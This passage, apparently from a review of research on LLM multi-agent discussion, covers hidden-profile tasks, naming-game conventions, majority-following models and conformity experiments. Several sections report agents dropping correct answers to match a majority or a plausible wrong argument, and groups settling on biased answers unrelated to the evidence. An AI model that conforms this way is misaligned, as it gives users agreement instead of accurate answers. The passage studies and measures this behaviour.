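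Some of these remedies may work partly because of how the tasks are designed. In a hidden profile, the leading option is always wrong at the start and the rare facts are always the useful ones. An instruction to doubt the leading option therefore pushes every group in the right direction, whether or not the agents weigh the evidence. Imel and colleagues tested a similar shortcut by giving a reader the facts that the fewest agents had stated. With this rule, Qwen's accuracy on HiddenBench was 88%. On CrossProfile, it ranged from 97% when the private facts supported the right option to 22% when they supported the rival, and averaged no better than choosing facts at random. Tests of a remedy should therefore include tasks on which the first majority is right, to see whether the group keeps its answer.

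### When the wrong answer is not the model's leaning

A group that fails a hidden-profile task may have followed the shared facts rather than the underlying model's prior leaning. The model may have no leaning on an invented question, such as which evacuation route to choose.

Imel and colleagues had models answer HiddenBench tasks without any facts. They used these answers only as a baseline, but the answers also show how the models respond without evidence. They were right on 34% to 37% of tasks, compared with about 33% for guessing. If groups had fallen back on these answers, they would have scored about the same. Instead, Qwen and DeepSeek groups scored about 24%, and Llama groups 32%. When given only the shared facts, Qwen and Llama, the two models tested this way, were each right about 5% of the time. The shared facts therefore probably caused many of the groups' errors. For Llama,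 the difference between the groups' score and the score without facts is too small to support that conclusion by itself.

These averages can't show whether the model has a leaning on any particular task. A model with no leaning and a model with strong but arbitrary leanings would both be right about a third of the time. Asking each question repeatedly, in different wordings and without the facts, would tell the two apart. Models can have leanings on invented tasks too. On CrossProfile, Qwen chose the right option 42% of the time with no facts, clearly more often than it would by guessing.

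Because most HiddenBench tasks have three options, comparing each group's answer with the evidence-free answer would help to separate the explanations.

| The model's evidence-free answer | If the group ends on the option that the shared facts favour | If the group ends on the right option |
|---|---|---|
| The option that the shared facts favour | Either the leaning or the shared facts could explain it | Private facts probably overcame both |
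| The right option | The shared facts probably overcame the leaning | Either pooling or the leaning could explain it |
| The third option | The shared facts are the likely cause | Pooling is the likely cause |

The third row is the most useful because each explanation predicts a different option there. If a group repeatedly chooses the third option, which neither the shared facts nor the full evidence supports, it has probably returned to the model's leaning.

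HiddenBench can't strongly test the effect of the model's own leaning if the model has none on most of the tasks. A better experiment would use questions on which the model reliably leans toward one answer, and divide among the agents facts that together support the other. It would also include versions in which the facts shared by all agents favor neither answer, so that agents couldn't reach the wrong answer by reading those facts correctly.

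## Groups that settle where the model alone would not

Some groups reliably settle on an answer that the underlying model doesn't favour when asked alone, even in experiments where there are no facts to discuss. This is evidence against the simplest version of the leaning explanation, in which agents only ever return to the model's direct answer. It doesn't support the pooling explanation either, because the agents in those experiments have no facts to pool.

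### A group bias that single agents lack

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, used a naming game like Tanaka's. At each turn, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from the same list. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent sees the results of its last five turns, but its prompt doesn't mention a wider group. In the main experiment, 24 agents chose among ten letters. Groups on all four models tested agreed on a single letter, and groups on three of the models did so within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

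Ashery and colleagues then cut the list to two letters, Q and M. With every model, agents with no history chose each letter about half the time, but the groups favoured one letter over the other. To find out why, they looked at how Llama 3.1-70B agents behaved on their third turn.

| The agent's first two turns | Chance that it now switches letter |
|---|---|
| Picked M, then Q, and missed both times | 85% (to M) |
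| Picked Q, then M, and missed both times | 45% (to Q) |
| Matched on Q, then missed with Q | 94% (to M) |
| Matched on M, then missed with M | 84% (to Q) |

An agent that treated M and Q alike would switch equally often in the first two rows, and equally often in the last two. Llama agents were more likely to switch to M than to Q. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, their chance of choosing M on the third turn was 56%, up from 51% on the first. Each match on M then made M more likely in later turns, until the whole group used it.

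So the model does have a leaning, but it appears only when the model has a history to react to. A direct answer tests only the case with no history, where Llama looks neutral.

The group could have merely amplified a slight preference that the agents had from the start. Llama chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 first turns, with a margin of error of about one point, so a tiny preference for M is possible.

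### How group size changes the bias

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (*PNAS*, August 2026) reports cases in which the group reverses its members' preference. The researchers used four models and eleven pairs of words, many with social meaning. For each of the 1,365 histories that an agent with a five-turn memory can have, they recorded how likely the model was to choose each word. They could then simulate thousands of agents without calling the model again.

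In groups of 24, interaction strengthened some individual preferences, overturned others, and created a group preference where individuals had none. Llama agents, for example, individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Amplifying a preference for "straight" could not have produced that result. Groups could also settle on opposite words when their models had nearly identical individual preferences. Given "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

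Larger groups were more predictable, as in Tanaka's games. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and essentially all runs with 1,000. An early lead can decide the outcome in a small group, so the agents' first preferences matter more there. In a large group, there is time for the model's responses to different histories to outweigh those preferences, which is how a pair of agents can settle on the model's first preference when a group of ten does not.

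For very large groups, the paper describes the process with an equation. Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents that have history *k*. Then

rate of change of *x*ₖ = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

where *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with history *i* has history *k* after meeting an agent with history *j*. The first term counts the agents that leave history *k*, and the double sum counts those that arrive at it. Complete agreement on either word is a resting point of the equation, but it may be unstable, so that a few dissenters are enough to start a drift away from it. For most of the word pairs, either only one word gives a stable agreement, or both do and the group's starting position leads to one of them.

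All the numbers in this equation come from asking single copies of the model what they would do. The group's choice therefore comes from the model's tendencies, although it cannot be predicted from the model's direct answer. The leaning explanation still holds if "leaning" is broadened to include how the model responds to other agents as well as what it answers alone.

The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Testing a single group size could therefore miss the effect or get its direction wrong. The agents exchanged single words rather than debating. When the researchers let agents add short justifications, neutral agents still formed biased groups and the bias grew with group size, but it is unclear whether reversals also occur in that setting.

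### Could the training data explain it?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that results of this kind may come from the models' training data. Naming games have long been studied in published work, so agents that agree on a name may be reproducing a result from that data. This is a serious problem for the claim that such agreement is a sign that AI agents form conventions the way people do.

Memorization is a weaker explanation for which name wins. The standard theory of the game treats the names as interchangeable, so a model that had memorized it would have no reason to favour M over Q. Memorization also would not explain why groups running on different models choose opposite words.

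Training data could still matter by giving words different associations. *Group size effects* accepts that individual preferences may reflect patterns in the training text, and adds that later training and the wording of the prompt probably contribute. It argues that the group's bias also depends on the histories agents build up, because the group can reverse its members' initial preference.

Whoever is right, the explanation for why agents agree changes little. If the training data produced all these tendencies, the group's answer would be even more clearly a product of the model, and it still wouldn't reflect any evidence about the question the agents were given.

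### Following the majority

Agents in a naming game earn points for matching each other's choices. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia removed that incentive in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. One agent at a time saw a list of every other agent's current choice between two options, then made its own. The options were random letters because words such as "yes" have associations of their own, as Dolan explains in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026).

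For nine of the ten models in the preprint, the agents' choices roughly fit Okawa's equation for biased consensus with no preference for either option. In the equation, β (beta) is how readily an agent conforms, which the researchers call the majority force. At β = 0, the agent is equally likely to choose either option. If 60% of the others have chosen an option, an agent with β = 1 chooses it 60% of the time, and one with β = 3 chooses it 77% of the time.

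When groups of 50 agents chose between two letters, agents on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while agents on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, agents' tendency to follow the majority weakened as groups grew. Unanimity became impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. All of these models are now old, but the more capable ones followed the majority more closely. Their unanimity was not evidence about the options, since neither letter was better.

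On real topics, a model may prefer one side. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the procedure with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from gun control to pizza against pasta. They added a bias *h*, so that the chance of choosing the first option is

*P* = ½[tanh(β(*m* + *h*)) + 1]

where *m* is again the group's average on a scale from −1 to 1. This is Okawa's full equation with β in place of *c* and β*h* in place of *b*, but here the researchers measured both numbers from the agents' choices.

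In one example, groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always moved towards self-identification. When 90% of the agents started on biological sex classification, almost every group stayed there. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups running the same model moved to renewable energy from every starting split.

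The equation predicts which of these will happen. A group can stay on the side its model disfavours if β is above 1 and the size of *h* is below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, this limit is 0.27. Suppose *h* is 0.1, so that an agent facing an even split chooses the favoured side 60% of the time. A group that starts heavily on the other side will stay there, with about 97% of its agents against the model's preference. If *h* is 0.3, an agent facing an even split chooses the favoured side 77% of the time, and the group returns to it from any start. With a stronger majority force the trap gets deeper. At β = 3, a majority can hold a group against a preference that would win 93% of choices at an even split.

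More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30% for GPT-5-mini. The researchers checked the prediction on 20 random pairs for each model, starting 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. The formula correctly predicted which groups would stay there and which would return to the favoured side.

When the researchers added 35 agents that always chose biological sex classification to the 50 Gemma agents, the group moved to that side and stayed there after the extra agents left. On renewable energy, adding even 225 agents with a fixed choice had no lasting effect.

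Each agent saw only a list of names and opinions, with no arguments and no record of its own previous choice, so the experiment probably overstates how far a majority would sway agents in a written debate. The estimate of the bias *h* also comes from choices made after seeing such a list. It may differ from the model's answer to the question alone, just as Llama's choices between Q and M changed once it had a history.

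Majorities can also override evidence that an agent has in front of it. Dolan describes a related preprint, *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, which adapts Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people often gave plainly wrong answers to match a group. Models answered simple visual questions, such as which of two lines matched a third, without error when alone. They began to give wrong answers when the prompt showed other participants doing so, and more often when it described them as scientists or judges than as children or chatbots.

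### Where changes of answer come from

An agent that changes its answer during a discussion may have responded to the others, or it may have answered differently just because it was answering a second time. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from a general knowledge and reasoning test. On 1,040 questions where the agents disagreed, each agent answered again under three conditions, always starting from its first answer. In the first it reconsidered alone, in the second it saw which options the others had chosen, and in the third it also read their reasoning.

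This gave 5,200 cases, one for each agent on each question. If an agent changed its answer when it reconsidered alone, Hao and colleagues counted the case as self-revision, whatever happened in the other conditions. They counted a case as conformity if the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone but switched to another agent's option after seeing the others' choices. In a further group of cases, the agent switched only after reading the others' reasoning.

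| Source of the change | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-revision | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Conformity | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Others' reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Of the remaining cases, 143 followed some other pattern and 1,687 showed no change. Self-revision was by far the most common source of change, but its frequency depends on the model. On the same test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

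The count of 960 may exaggerate the influence of other agents. An agent can keep its answer in one run and change it in the next by chance, and if the new answer happens to match another agent's, the case counts as conformity. By the paper's totals, agents changed their answers after seeing the others' choices but not when reconsidering alone in 1,094 cases, and did the reverse in 581. These numbers would be about equal if seeing the choices had no effect. The difference of 513, or about 10% of all cases, is a more cautious estimate of the changes that seeing the choices added, though it may be too low because agreement from others can also stop an agent from changing. Having each agent reconsider alone twice would show how often it changes its answer in one run but not the other by chance.

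Conformity corrected slightly more answers than it made wrong. Among the agents that started wrong and stayed wrong when they reconsidered alone, 49% had no other agent with the right answer to copy, which limited how many answers conformity could correct. In a further test, Hao and colleagues chose the other four agents' answers themselves. Accuracy was 6% when none of the four was right, 14% when one was, 61% when two were and 89% when three were. The second right answer raised accuracy far more than the first, which suggests that the agents were largely counting how many others gave each answer. An agent that could recognize a right answer on its merits would gain most from the first one it saw.

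Reading one another's reasoning didn't make the agents' majority vote more accurate. The majority was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions after agents reconsidered alone, and on the same share after they read the others' reasoning.

If an agent changes its answer only after reading reasons, the change looks more like a response to evidence. To test this, Hao and colleagues showed models a wrong answer from a single peer and varied the accompanying text. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer, in percent.

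| Text with the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| A claim that the answer is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| General text that doesn't address the problem | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| A plausible but wrong solution | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer more often when it came with text that looked like reasoning but didn't support it than when it was simply asserted. The same text made DeepSeek less likely to adopt the answer. A plausible wrong solution persuaded all three models most often. The researchers picked questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so its rates would be lower in an ordinary discussion. The more persuasive texts were also longer. Still, the results show that a bad argument may sway an agent.

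### One sentence about trust

How much agents agree can change a great deal even when the question, the models and the rules of the discussion stay the same. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added statements to the agents' prompts describing how favourably the agents regarded one another, how far they trusted one another's claims, or how they responded to one another's proposals. Each team had three different models, which answered independently and then revised their answers twice after reading the others'.

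One of the largest effects was on a team of open models, on questions where its members first disagreed. The team reached unanimity on 34% of these questions when the prompts described the agents as resistant to one another's influence, and on 77% when the prompts described them as receptive. Unanimous wrong answers rose from 11% to 32% of the questions, and unanimous right answers rose from about 23% to 45%. Agreement was therefore less reliable among the receptive agents, with 58% of their unanimous answers correct, compared with 67% for the resistant agents.

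On questions with known answers, telling agents that all their relations were positive gave lower accuracy than saying nothing about relations in 10 of 12 comparisons. Even telling them that their relations were neutral lowered both accuracy and the rate of consensus in all 12. Each team mixed three models, so there is no single model's direct answer to compare with the team's. But an experimenter who used unanimity to measure the strength of the evidence would have concluded that the evidence had more than doubled in strength, when only the description of the agents had changed.

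### When a departure counts as integration

Groups may also depart from the model's direct answer on moral questions. *Group size effects* mentions earlier work in which groups of three agents made more utilitarian judgments than single models, giving more weight to an action's total benefits and harms. If all three agents read the same dilemma, they had no separate facts to combine. The shift alone doesn't show whether they persuaded one another with good arguments or the exchange amplified a tendency that a single answer doesn't reveal.

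The same is true of the factory example, even though it has a right answer. If the group ends on NO, the agents may have combined their four facts. But if three started on NO because their prompts assigned them that side, the fourth might simply have joined them. Reversing the facts while keeping the same starting sides would separate the two cases.

When a group of agents settles on a different answer from the one the model gives alone, the group has pooled evidence only if its answer depends on that evidence. None of the naming games or majority experiments gave agents any evidence, so the groups in them could not have reached their answers by pooling it.
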